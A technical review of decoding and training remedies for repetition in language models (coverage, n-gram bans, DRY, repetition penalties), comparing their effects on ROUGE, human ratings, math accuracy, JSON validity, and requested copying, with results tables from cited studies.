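The labels in brackets show which documents the model can see. Suppose one candidate word has a logit of 5 with all the documents, 6 without the overused ones and 3 with only the overused ones. Another has logits of 5.5, 3 and 6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first word rises to 6.5 and the second falls to 4, so the word supported by the less-used documents now ranks higher. This method changes the logits directly, so it works with sampling, unlike a beam-search penalty. However, the model has to process three versions of the prompt for every token.

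The adjustment raised the share of known correct answers that the set of responses contained by 1.07 percentage points across five random seeds and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In another comparison, the gain was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The system tracks whole documents between answers, so it would not detect repetition within a single answer.

*Automating Comment Generation for Smart Contract from Bytecode* (2025) still uses the coverage vector and loss, in an encoder-decoder network that can copy from its input. *BLooP* (2026), a summarization method for large language models, cites coverage as earlier work but encourages copying instead of tracking attention. It raises the probability of words that would complete a two-word sequence found in the source.

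Work on image captions suggests that the connection between attention and repetition still holds in newer models. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) found that simply amplifying a model's attention to an image made the sentences in its captions more alike, because they kept describing the same things. Captions were more varied when the paper's method selected more of the image's tokens as the text went on.

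## What bans and coverage penalties do to ROUGE, fluency and relevance

Researchers who added bans or coverage penalties to summarizers judged the results mainly by ROUGE, and the scores usually rose. But a higher ROUGE score is weak evidence that a summary reads better, because a repeated word usually lowers the score no more than any other wrong word. Human ratings are scarcer, and in one experiment the model with the highest ROUGE scores got the worst ratings.

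### How ROUGE scores a repeated word

Suppose the human reference is "the mayor opened the new bridge on Monday after delays" and a machine writes "the mayor opened the bridge on Tuesday with local officials". Both have ten words, and six of the machine's words match the reference, so ROUGE-1 recall, precision and F1 are all 0.6.

If the model instead repeats its opening and ends with "the mayor opened" rather than "with local officials", the score is still 0.6. The reference contains "mayor" and "opened" once each and "the" twice, and the summary's first four words have already used up those matches. This limit on how many times a word can match, called clipping, stops a model from raising its score by writing "bridge" ten times. It also means that extra copies count the same as new words that aren't in the reference.

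A trigram ban would forbid the last "opened". The table compares the first two endings with two that the ban might produce.

| Last three words of the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with local officials" | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "the mayor opened" | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "the mayor said" | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "the mayor new" | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The sensible replacement adds nothing to ROUGE-1, while the ungrammatical one adds a tenth because "new" happens to be in the reference. A ban therefore raises ROUGE-1 only if the substitutes match the reference, and the score doesn't fall if they make no sense. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, so some kinds of nonsense can lower them, but here the repeated words contributed no matches, so replacing them couldn't lower either score.

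The result is similar if the machine adds "the mayor opened" to the end of its ten words instead of replacing anything. The summary then has 13 words, and F1 drops from 0.60 to 0.52. Three new wrong words would lower F1 by the same amount. Recall stays at 0.60 either way.

Real summaries can also score well on ROUGE-1 despite bad grammar. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a network to pick out the words of an article that were likely to appear in its summary. When they joined the selected phrases without rewriting them, the result scored 42.0 on ROUGE-1 (papers usually multiply the score by 100), compared with 41.2 for their complete summarizer. Yet one output began "a man food his first hamburger wrongfully for 36 years." ROUGE-2 did reflect the problem, with scores of 15.9 for the joined phrases and 18.7 for the complete summarizer.

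Bans tend to raise ROUGE on news articles, probably because the summarizers of that period copied most of their text, so a model that can't repeat a sentence will usually copy a different one. Gehrmann and colleagues found that 50% of the words their best ordinary copying networks took from an article also occurred in the human summary. A newly copied sentence should match less often than that, because the first sentences have already used some of the words in the human summary, but it will still match more than a repeat would.

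### Training a model to raise its ROUGE score

Xu and Fung (2019), in *A Novel Repetition Normalized Adversarial Reward for Headline Generation*, found that training a model to maximize ROUGE made it repeat itself more, which suggests that ROUGE does not penalize repetition. They first trained a network to write headlines for New York Times articles using likelihood and the coverage loss that discourages repeated attention. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the network writes a headline and becomes more likely to write similar ones if its reward is higher than expected. The reward was the ROUGE-L score against the newspaper's own headline.

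The table includes three variations. In the first, the researchers mixed the reward with ordinary likelihood training. In the second, they multiplied the reward by the share of a headline's tokens that were distinct. In the third, they combined this reduced reward with the output of a second network trained to distinguish human headlines from generated ones.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Repeated tokens |
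|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with coverage | 24.68 | 10.92 | 21.78 | 9.54% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 28.65 | 9.70 | 23.89 | 13.42% |
| ROUGE-L reward and likelihood | 26.64 | 11.87 | 23.54 | 10.28% |
| ROUGE-L reward, reduced for repeats | 27.51 | 9.39 | 23.54 | 4.23% |
| Reduced reward and second network | 27.92 | 10.27 | 24.03 | 4.56% |

The headlines in this collection average 8.6 words, so a repetition rate of 13.42% means slightly more than one repeated word per headline. The ROUGE reward raised ROUGE-1 by four points but increased repetition by two fifths. Reducing the reward for repeats cut repetition by more than two thirds and lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.35 points. Judged by ROUGE-L alone, the less repetitive model would seem slightly worse.

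One of Xu and Fung's examples shows how a repeat can raise a ROUGE score. The newspaper's headline was "edging closer to another title in manchester". After likelihood training, the network produced "manchester united to retain second english premier title", which scored 26.43 on ROUGE-L. After training on the ROUGE reward, it produced "manchester united to second title in manchester united", which scored 52.86.

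The longest sequence that the second headline shares with the newspaper's is "to", "title", "in" and "manchester". The first "manchester" comes too early to be part of it, so the repeated one supplies the fourth match. If the headline had stopped before the repeat, the plain F1 would have been about 46 instead of 53. Clipping doesn't prevent this gain because the first "manchester" had not used up the match. A trigram ban wouldn't have blocked the repeat either, since only two words in a row recur.

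Removing repetition did not make the headlines fluent. With the reduced reward, the network still produced headlines that broke off, such as "for opera singer, a tenor to the". Xu and Fung judged the headlines more natural after they added the second network, but they did not ask other people to rate them.

Fu and colleagues noticed the same insensitivity in translation. The strictest version of rebalanced encoding removed more than half of the repetition, while ROUGE-L went from 60.6 to 60.0. But repetition was rare to begin with, so even a sensitive score could not have risen much.

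### Comparing the remedies on one summarizer

Most of the direct evidence on bans and coverage penalties comes from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 online news articles. The short highlights that the website published with each article serve as its human summary. Gehrmann and colleagues started with a network that could copy words from the article and added three decoding rules in turn: the length adjustment, their coverage penalty and the trigram ban from Paulus and colleagues.

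| Decoding | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 36.3 | 16.2 | 33.4 |
| Length adjustment added | 38.0 | 16.8 | 35.0 |
| Coverage penalty added | 38.9 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Trigram ban added | 39.1 | 17.4 | 36.1 |

The length adjustment, which doesn't target repetition, produced more than half of the total gain in ROUGE-1. The coverage penalty added 0.9 points and the ban added 0.2.

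The coverage penalty and the ban remove many of the same repeats, so the results don't show that the coverage penalty works better. Suppose that 100 of the summaries repeat a sentence, and that each remedy alone would fix 80 of them, including 70 that both would fix. Whichever remedy the researchers add first fixes 80, and the other fixes only 10 more. To compare them fairly, Gehrmann and colleagues would also have had to test the ban without the coverage penalty. They wrote that every rule improves the scores even when added to the other two, but their table supports this only for the ban.

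Longer summaries have more room for repeats, so the coverage penalty may have improved scores more after the length adjustment than it would have alone. Length also affects comparisons between papers. On New York Times articles, Gehrmann and colleagues' summarizer beat a likelihood-trained model from Paulus and colleagues on ROUGE-2, 30.13 to 27.43, but lost on ROUGE-L, 39.67 to 40.41. Gehrmann's team suspected that their decoding settings had produced summaries of a different length, but they could not check because they did not have the Paulus team's summaries.

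The ban's gain of 0.2 is also close to the limits of measurement. See and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals of up to 0.25 points on either side of their own summarizers' ROUGE scores, using a test set from the same collection. Two versions of one model can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same articles, so the ban may well have helped, but Gehrmann and colleagues reported no significance test for it.

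#### Penalties at decoding and coverage in training

In See and colleagues' experiments, training the same kind of network with coverage raised ROUGE-1 from 36.44 to 39.53, ROUGE-2 from 15.66 to 17.28 and ROUGE-L from 33.42 to 36.38. Coverage added only 512 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million. As evidence that their decoding-time penalty matches coverage training, Gehrmann and colleagues reported a summarizer that scored 39.12, 17.35 and 36.12 on the same measures.

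Those three scores match the last row of the table above after rounding. The summarizer apparently used the length adjustment and the trigram ban as well as the coverage penalty, so the finding applies to all three rules together. With the length adjustment and coverage penalty but no ban, ROUGE-1 was 38.9, about 0.6 below the score with trained coverage.

See and colleagues also used METEOR, which can give credit for synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem. Coverage raised the METEOR score from 16.65 to 18.72, a statistically significant gain, so the improvement does not depend only on exact matches with the reference.

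Both approaches still scored below a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article, which got 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L. News articles put the most important facts first, and the human highlights often keep the article's wording. See and colleagues concluded that ROUGE gives higher scores to safe choices such as selecting early content and keeping the article's phrasing. Boutkan, Rau and colleagues found that coverage makes summaries more extractive, so some of its ROUGE gain may come from closer copying, although no experiment has separated this from the effect of removing repeats.

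A relevant, fluent summary can even score zero on ROUGE. In one of See and colleagues' examples, the article reports how smugglers offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers, and the human summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring." They point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, though it shares no words with the reference. If a remedy for repetition led a model to write this sentence, the ROUGE score would make the remedy look like a failure.

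### When a ban removes useful sentences

Extractive summarizers, which build a summary from whole sentences of the article, apply the trigram ban when choosing sentences. They take sentences in order of predicted score, skipping any that shares a trigram with those already taken. This cannot make a sentence ungrammatical or alter a name, because the program never changes a word. But it can exclude a sentence with important new information just because three consecutive words match.

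Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, reported results with and without this rule on two news collections: CNN/Daily Mail and NYT-50, which consists of New York Times articles whose human summaries have at least 50 words. The table shows the scores for BERTSum, an extractive summarizer that uses the pretrained language model BERT to read the article.

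| Collection | Trigram rule | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Off | 42.33 | 19.88 | 38.86 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | On | 42.97 | 20.09 | 39.43 |
| NYT-50 | Off | 48.37 | 29.25 | 40.72 |
| NYT-50 | On | 47.58 | 28.40 | 39.95 |

For all nine models for which they gave both sets of scores, the rule raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail by 0.4 to 0.8 points and lowered it on NYT-50 by 0.5 to 0.8 points. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L moved in the same directions. The differences are small but too consistent to be chance. Li, Xiao and colleagues add that the rule can also lower scores on PubMed and arXiv, two collections of research papers, but they give no figures.

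These results complicate Paulus and colleagues' argument for the ban, which was that human news summaries almost never repeat a trigram. A person who has already written "the Board of Education" can write "the board" the next time. An extractive summarizer has to copy a sentence whole or leave it out, so the ban removes the entire sentence to avoid repeating the phrase. This problem should be worse for research papers, which repeat long technical terms that their authors have good reasons not to vary. Li, Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

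The trigram rule also affects how much other parts of a model appear to help. In one experiment, the researchers forced some attention heads in a small summarizer to link each word only to its other occurrences in the article. This raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail by 0.03 points without the trigram rule and by 0.67 points with it, possibly because such heads favour sentences full of the article's most frequent words. Those sentences are likely to overlap, so the heads would help only when something stops the summarizer from picking several similar ones. The experiment is another reason not to treat the gains in Gehrmann and colleagues' table as fixed properties of each rule.

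### Stronger summarizers gain less from a ban

The ban mattered less as summarizers improved. Bao and Zhang (2022), in *A General Contextualized Rewriting Framework for Text Summarization*, removed it from several models and measured the average drop across the three ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Model | How it writes a summary | Average loss without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| BERTSum, extractive | Copies whole sentences | 0.59 |
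| BERT-Rewriter | Rewrites sentences that another model has chosen | 0.22 |
| BART and BART-Rewriter | Write freely, or rewrite chosen sentences, with a pretrained encoder-decoder | About 0.1 |
| BART-JointSR | Chooses and rewrites sentences in turn | 0 |

Bao and Zhang treat the ROUGE a model loses without the ban as a sign of how much redundant text it produces. The last model also had the highest ROUGE scores in their paper (44.72, 21.78 and 41.70), and it did not need the ban to reach them. But a model that loses no ROUGE may still repeat itself, since removing repeats can leave ROUGE unchanged, as in the example of the mayor.

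BART-JointSR also raises a question about coverage penalties. Before it writes each summary sentence, the model chooses one sentence of the article to work from, and it sometimes chooses the same one twice. Used alone as a summary, the chosen sentences scored 39.45 on ROUGE-1, and deleting the duplicates raised this to 42.43. The model's rewritten summary, in which the duplicates had become different sentences, scored 44.72.

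Human writers also seem to draw on the same source sentence more than once. When Bao and Zhang matched each sentence of the human summaries to the most similar sentence in the article, some article sentences came up repeatedly. Returning to a source sentence is therefore often legitimate, especially if it is long and contains several facts. A coverage penalty counts attention to individual tokens, so it would not penalize two summary sentences for using different halves of a source sentence, unless both had to refer to the same name in it.

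### What human readers prefer

Paulus and colleagues collected human ratings that give reason not to rely on ROUGE. They took 100 random test articles from CNN/Daily Mail and showed people each article, its human summary and the summaries from three versions of their model, without saying which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. The three versions differed only in training, with one trained on likelihood, one on a ROUGE-L reward and one on a mixture of the two.

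| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries by a wide margin, and people also found them less relevant. They usually went wrong near the end, with a run of short, broken-off sentences. One summary of a motor-racing article included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained model's summary scored 41.6 and the mixture's scored 44.0.

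All three models used the trigram ban, so the ratings can't show whether it helps or hurts readers. They do show that obeying the ban doesn't guarantee fluency, since a string of fragments rarely repeats a three-word sequence. The fragments probably came from the reward. Xu and Fung's headline network also tended to break off after training on ROUGE-L, and a trigram ban would seldom affect a nine-word headline.

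#### A ban against a coverage penalty

These experiments also don't show whether readers prefer summaries written with a ban or with a coverage penalty. Gehrmann and colleagues applied both to one summarizer but collected no human ratings, and Paulus and colleagues had no version without the ban. The two methods probably have different drawbacks, because a ban can force the model to use a word to which it assigns a low probability.

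A coverage penalty only re-ranks partial summaries, so each sentence should stay about as fluent as before. Relevance is more likely to suffer, because the summary with the least repeated attention may avoid the article's main subject. A proper test would run the same summarizer with neither a ban nor a coverage penalty, with each alone and with both, keep the summaries to a similar length, and ask people to rate fluency and relevance separately.

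Nair and Singh (2021), in *On Reducing Repetition in Abstractive Summarization*, extended coverage and temporal attention to single tokens and also tried unlikelihood training. They report that these techniques reduced repetition and made summaries more informative on CNN/Daily Mail, and that human evaluation confirmed this.

#### Blocked text against text from a retrained model

The clearest evidence from human evaluation of a hard ban concerns open-ended writing. Welleck and colleagues tested beam search from their likelihood-trained network with and without a ban on repeated four-token runs. In one set of pairwise comparisons, evaluators compared each machine version with the real continuation from Wikipedia.

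| Machine version | Readers who preferred the human text | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training, beam search | 85% | 20 |
| Likelihood training, top-p sampling at 0.9 | 69% | 55 |
| Likelihood training, beam search with the ban | 68% | 71 |
| Both unlikelihood penalties, beam search | 64% | 72 |

The ban seems to have made the text more natural, bringing it level with top-p sampling. This comparison is indirect, because nobody chose between the blocked and unblocked versions. The first row also includes only 20 judgements, so the difference between 85% and 68% could easily be chance.

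Welleck and colleagues also compared blocked text directly with text from the model they retrained with both unlikelihood penalties. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's text in 50 comparisons and the blocked text in 34, which is not a statistically significant difference. Other researchers in the field, who did not know which model had written which text, preferred the retrained model's text by 25 to 9, a statistically significant difference.

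The blocked continuations could not repeat any four-token run, while 1.3% of such runs in the retrained model's text were repeats. The experts therefore chose the text with slightly more repetition. One likely reason is its wider vocabulary. Across the test set, beam search from the likelihood-trained model produced about 9,500 different words, while the retrained model produced 19,100 and the human text contained 19,800. Banning long repeated runs removes repeated phrases but doesn't directly correct a preference for common words. Welleck and colleagues note that developers often use such bans in dialogue systems, and they cite earlier studies that link overuse of common words to people finding a text dull.

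Welleck and colleagues also had trouble finding reliable raters. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, they included two questions that paired a genuine Wikipedia continuation with a greedy one. In one, the claim that a critic had called a film "a film of the highest order" appeared three times in the greedy text. They discarded the answers of the 61% of workers who got at least one of the two questions wrong. Untrained readers may overlook repetition that seems obvious to a researcher, which could explain why the crowdworkers and experts differed. A small study with unfiltered raters could therefore miss a real difference between two remedies.

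#### Ratings for accuracy

These summarizers are now mostly of historical interest, since current language models have billions of parameters. By 2022, researchers were also changing how they rated summaries. That year, Bao and Zhang asked three people to score summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 5 on each of informativeness, conciseness, readability, and faithfulness to the article.

The extractive BERTSum, which copies whole sentences, scored a perfect 5.00 for faithfulness but only 3.41 for readability. A version of BERTSum that writes its own sentences scored 4.80 and 4.06, although its ROUGE-1 was more than a point lower. BART-JointSR, the model that lost nothing when Bao and Zhang removed the trigram ban, scored highest for readability (4.59) and conciseness (4.15). Bao and Zhang did not ask people to rate the models with and without the ban, so the ratings do not show its effect. The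 ratings also cover only thirty articles, a small sample for differences of a few tenths of a point.

A ban's worst errors, such as changing Maria Okonkwo to Maria Okafor, are most likely to show up in faithfulness ratings. The sentence is still fluent and ROUGE-1 loses at most one matching word, so only a rater who checks the names against the article would find the mistake.

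## Blocking repetition in reasoning, structured output and long text

Bans and penalties on reused text barely hurt current language models' performance on some tasks but hurt it a great deal on others. The harm depends mostly on whether the output needed the blocked tokens. A loop adds nothing to an answer, so blocking it does no harm. But a mathematical derivation repeats expressions from line to line, a data file repeats punctuation in every record, and users sometimes ask for the same sentence five times. Decoding rules only compare strings of tokens, so they block or penalize this useful repetition along with loops.

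### Mathematical reasoning

Weidmann and colleagues tested three remedies on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used GSM8K (school-level word problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and MT-Bench (conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10).

| Decoding | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.1% | 79.2% | 8.95 |
| DRY | 92.0% | 79.1% | 8.97 |
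| Repetition penalty | 88.4% | 76.8% | 8.61 |
| N-gram ban | 81.2% | 71.4% | 8.12 |

The ban lowered the model's score on word problems by 10.9 points, while DRY, which penalizes only tokens that would continue an earlier phrase, caused no measurable drop. It's unclear how strict the ban was. The published settings list a ban on repeating four-token runs, which would make any repeated run of five impossible, yet 3.5% of the tokens in this model's other test outputs extended a match of four or more tokens with earlier text. If the ban actually covered only longer runs, a four-token ban would probably have lowered the score more.

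Chen and Wang found that DRY did much more harm in smaller models. They ran Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and the 500 harder competition problems of MATH-500. Each model answered every problem once per decoding rule, with the same random seed and up to 8,192 tokens, and had to put its final answer in a box. The table also includes DRY-C, which combines DRY with the count term, and the count term alone. The count term acts only when the same 24 tokens have already been followed by the same next token at least twice.

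| Model and benchmark | Default settings | DRY | DRY-C | Count term alone, change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | −1.0 points |

DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points. The changes in the last column are all small enough to be chance, so the loss must come from DRY's own penalty, which starts at the third token of a repeated phrase. Derivations constantly reuse expressions of that length.

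In one MATH-500 answer, Qwen derived (a+5)(b+2) in its working and then miscopied it as (a+5)(a+2) in the box. If each symbol is one token, DRY's penalty rises from 0.8 at the first plus sign of the copy to 4.29 at the second opening bracket and 7.5 at "b", where it divides the odds of "b" by about 1,800. The model could still write the earlier symbols because little else makes sense in their place. At "b", however, "a" was a plausible alternative, and DRY did not penalize it because only the single bracket before it matched the earlier text.

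Other answers never finished. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that Qwen solved by default and missed with DRY, 58 hit the token limit, possibly because the penalty kept making the model reword its reasoning. Llama more often finished with a wrong answer, as on 82 of the 102 MATH-500 problems it lost. Some of its GSM8K answers were correct but not boxed. When Chen and Wang also scored unboxed answers, Llama's loss on GSM8K shrank from 5.1 to 3.6 points, but both models still lost more than 10 points on MATH-500.

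The two studies got different results partly because Weidmann and colleagues had DRY search the last 1,024 tokens for matches, while Chen and Wang had it search the last 4,096. When Chen and Wang shortened the range to 1,024, Qwen regained 5.0 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its default, and Llama's score hardly changed. The rest of the gap may come from model size and problem difficulty, since Weidmann and colleagues tested one large model on comparatively easy problems. Testing a large model on hard problems would help settle the question. Both teams also have a stake in the result, since Weidmann invented DRY and Chen and Wang propose a replacement for part of it.

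Leaving loops unchecked also hurts reasoning models. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, ran open reasoning models on two sets of competition problems. With greedy decoding, 50% to 61% of the answers ended in a loop. A truncation rule called top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logit is within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, reduced that to between 3% and 21% and raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points. Because top-nσ does not penalize reuse, it should not damage copied expressions.

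### Structured output

A model writing a data file can get stuck in a loop and reach the token limit before it closes the file. A penalty on repetition can prevent such loops, but it can also stop the model from writing punctuation that the format requires.

Hollows measured how a repetition penalty affects structured output. A Qwen code-writing model with 7 billion parameters had to produce JSON objects for 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an object may or must contain. Without a penalty, 97% of the objects were valid. With the penalty at 1.1, 95.5% were valid, and at 1.3 only 23% were. Most of the valid objects at 1.3 were for schemas with no required fields, which a nearly empty object can satisfy.

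The collapse also occurred in two other inference programs, vLLM (24% valid) and llama.cpp (29%). Limiting the penalty to the last 64 tokens, the default in llama.cpp, lowered validity there to 12%. Hollows attributes this to the short window, which concentrates the penalty on recent punctuation that the grammar requires. Applying the penalty to log probabilities instead of logits kept validity at 97% even at a penalty of 1.3. However, the comparison favors the log-probability version because it also suppresses repetition less at the same setting.

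Chen and Wang found the opposite effect when they asked for long structured answers, such as lists of JSON records. A mild repetition penalty of 1.1 raised the share of valid JSON from 26.7% to 51.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.3% to 35.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The results probably differ because the models failed at different rates without a penalty. Hollows's model already produced valid JSON 97% of the time, so the penalty had little room to help. Without the penalty, many of Chen and Wang's outputs looped until they hit the length limit, so adding it repaired more files than it broke.

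Their full experiment put 24 prompts of this kind to five models, 15 times each.

| Decoding | Answers with a loop, out of 1,800 | Answers that looped to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

DRY left so many loops because of its sequence breakers, which the count term ignores when matching. For the models with the default settings, nine in ten loops lasted until the limit. With the count term, loops still started but almost never lasted.

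Ending loops did not reliably produce better files. The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order, on the same prompts. The fifth row combines DRY with the count term, applied as a hard ban.

| Decoding | Answers with a loop, out of 360 | Valid JSON | Requested items produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 75 / 58 | 26.7% / 13.3% | 34.0% / 66.1% |
| DRY | 44 / 33 | 31.1% / 26.7% | 40.5% / 71.5% |
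| DRY-C | 8 / 6 | 31.1% / 22.2% | 38.2% / 73.1% |
| Count term alone | 16 / 8 | 44.4% / 26.7% | 36.3% / 66.6% |
| DRY with hard ban | 0 / 0 | 20.0% / 20.0% | 39.5% / 72.0% |
| DRY without breakers | 0 / 0 | 17.8% / 11.1% | 42.7% / 60.7% |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 19 / 85 | 15.6% / 4.4% | 39.6% / 43.3% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 31 / 7 | 51.1% / 35.6% | 52.9% / 63.3% |

The hard ban left no detectable loop, but only 20.0% of its JSON outputs were valid on each model. A plausible reason is that records in a list often share long stretches of field names and punctuation, and once two identical stretches have appeared, the ban forbids the correct next token. The count term subtracts only 0.8 at that point, which a strongly preferred token can easily overcome. But each JSON figure comes from just 45 outputs. The hard ban produced 9 valid files on each model, against 14 and 10 for DRY-C and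 14 and 12 for DRY. On Llama, the ban produced only one fewer valid file than DRY-C, so the evidence that a hard ban is worse than a steep penalty is thin.

The two other rows with low validity have a clearer explanation. Without breakers, DRY penalizes required punctuation. In Weidmann and colleagues' test, it did so at 28.4% of steps, compared with 1.2% with breakers. The frequency penalty builds up on punctuation just as it does on common words. Even at the low setting of 0.1, a list with 300 separate quotation-mark tokens would end with a penalty of 30 on that token. Llama produced only 43.3% of the requested items under the frequency penalty, compared with 66.1% by default.

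#### Correct records

Output with valid syntax can still have the wrong contents, so Chen and Wang wrote 24 more tasks with a single correct answer, such as looking up, sorting or joining records. They scored each output by the share of complete records it got right (an F1 score). Loops almost never occurred on these tasks, so the scores mostly reflect the harm done by the remedies.

The default settings scored 31.3% on Qwen and 31.5% on Llama. DRY lowered these scores to 18.6% and 24.8%, and DRY-C lowered them to 20.9% and 22.9%. The count term alone scored 26.5% and 26.8%, and its remaining gap to the default could be chance. But the count term can also penalize text without loops. Chen and Wang applied its rule to loop-free structured answers that the models had written with default settings, and found that it would have penalized at least one token in 37.9% of Qwen's answers and 18.9%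 of Llama's.

#### Readers' preferences

Human readers notice the damage to formatting. Weidmann and colleagues had three raters compare each of 600 pairs of answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. DRY preserved formatting better than a repetition penalty of 1.15 in 64% of comparisons and worse in 8%. Raters often remarked that the repetition penalty "broke bulleted lists". Compared with the same model without any remedy for repetition, DRY was better at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%, and about equal on fluency and formatting. The raters did not check whether the answers were correct, and Chen and Wang found that DRY did the most harm to correctness.

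### Copying on request

Requests for exact repetition are the hardest case for these remedies, because they block the very text the user asked for. On Chen and Wang's 12 copying tasks, an answer counted as a success if it contained the required number of copies, ignoring differences in spacing.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, default | Llama-3.1-8B, DRY | Qwen3-4B, default | Qwen3-4B, DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
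| Copy a sentence 5 or 8 times | 100% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| Copy a paragraph 3 times | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Repeat a chorus after each of 4 verses | 70% | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| Put a fixed line in each of 5 to 8 items | 100% | 8% | 82% | 0% |
| All tasks | 95% | 10% | 91% | 12% |

Only Qwen's choruses survived. Their lines are short and end in newlines, which DRY treats as breakers, so its match starts again on every line. Adding the count term did not change the totals for either model, presumably because DRY had already prevented the copies.

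Using the count term alone recovered about half of what DRY had lost. On a stricter set of 16 tasks with 160 attempts per model, Llama succeeded 120 times by default, 17 times with DRY and 62 times with the count term. Qwen succeeded 126, 29 and 76 times. But on the four tasks that asked for blocks of short lines, the count term did worse than DRY. Out of 40 attempts, Llama succeeded 9 times with the count term and 17 with DRY, and Qwen succeeded 2 times and 12 times. The count term ignores breakers, which lets it catch loops in JSON but also makes it penalize blocks that the user wanted.

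The same conflict appears when a data file has to contain boilerplate. Ten of Chen and Wang's tasks required a fixed note of more than 25 tokens in every record. By default, Qwen scored 37.8% on these tasks and Llama 24.8%. Under DRY and DRY-C, both models scored zero on all ten. They inserted extra spaces into the later copies, which breaks the match DRY looks for. A person might not notice the difference, but a program that compares the notes would reject them. With the count term alone, Qwen scored only 5.5% and Llama 3.6%, because the notes are long enough for the term to act from the third copy on.

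Weidmann and colleagues report better results for DRY on prompts that call for refrains, recurring names and repeated labels. In their tests, it roughly halved the rate at which the output continued an earlier phrase, and left more legitimate repetition intact than an n-gram ban did. If a prompt asks for a refrain, though, halving the repetition may remove part of it. Weidmann and colleagues counted repeated phrases, while Chen and Wang checked whether the output contained the requested copies.

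### Reports that cite measurements

In an experiment on voice comparison, banning repetition both improved and harmed the same set of answers. In *CoLMbo-SV*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two recordings, describe the acoustic evidence, and conclude whether the same person is speaking. A typical report from the finished system cites about 100 numbers, such as the average pitch of each voice. Grounding is the share of those numbers that match measurements from the recordings.

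The researchers tried four decoding settings on 200 pairs of recordings. They used greedy decoding and a version of the model that received the measurements as learned vectors instead of text.

| Repetition penalty | N-gram ban | Grounding | Repeated trigrams | Reports with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.740 | 27.7% | 6.0% |
| 1.15 | None | 0.728 | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| 1.15 | Six tokens | 0.696 | 7.0% | 1.5% |
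| 1.15 | Four tokens | 0.678 | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Without a remedy, some reports looped until they hit the length limit and never reached a conclusion. The penalty more than halved the repetition but did not help the model finish. Adding the four-token ban to the penalty cut the number of reports without a verdict from 16 to 1, but the share of correct numbers fell by five percentage points. Baali and colleagues explain that the ban also blocks the names of acoustic features, which the report format has to repeat.

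Blocking repetition may also corrupt numbers. The model first lists its evidence and then discusses it, so the same value can come up twice. If the vocabulary gives each digit and the decimal point its own token, "146.4" takes five tokens, and a four-token ban prevents the model from writing it a second time. A six-token ban allows the second copy unless the word before it also matches. This could explain the drop in grounding between the last two rows, but the researchers did not test it. Part of the drop could also come from the scoring, since a report that loops on a correct number may get credit for it each time.

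The final system used the penalty with the six-token ban. Feeding it the measurements as text improved accuracy more than any of these decoding settings. A model that can copy values from its input can rely less on memory to produce them. With the text input, grounding rose to 0.820 on a larger set of 600 pairs, compared with 0.686 for the variant in the decoding test.

### Long fiction

Exact copying rarely matters in a story, so a repetition penalty should do little harm. The evidence supports this, but it also suggests that removing loops doesn't make the writing better.

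Roush and colleagues had eight models write fiction and prevented them from stopping before 16,000 tokens. Under five truncation rules at a temperature of 1, between 95% and 100% of the stories ended in a loop. Adding DRY reduced this to between 27% and 38%. Another language model graded passages from the stories on a scale of 1 to 10, and DRY changed the score by at most 0.2 points in either direction across all the rules and temperatures. With top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, the loop rate fell from 95% to 38%, while the score went from 3.2 to 3.4.

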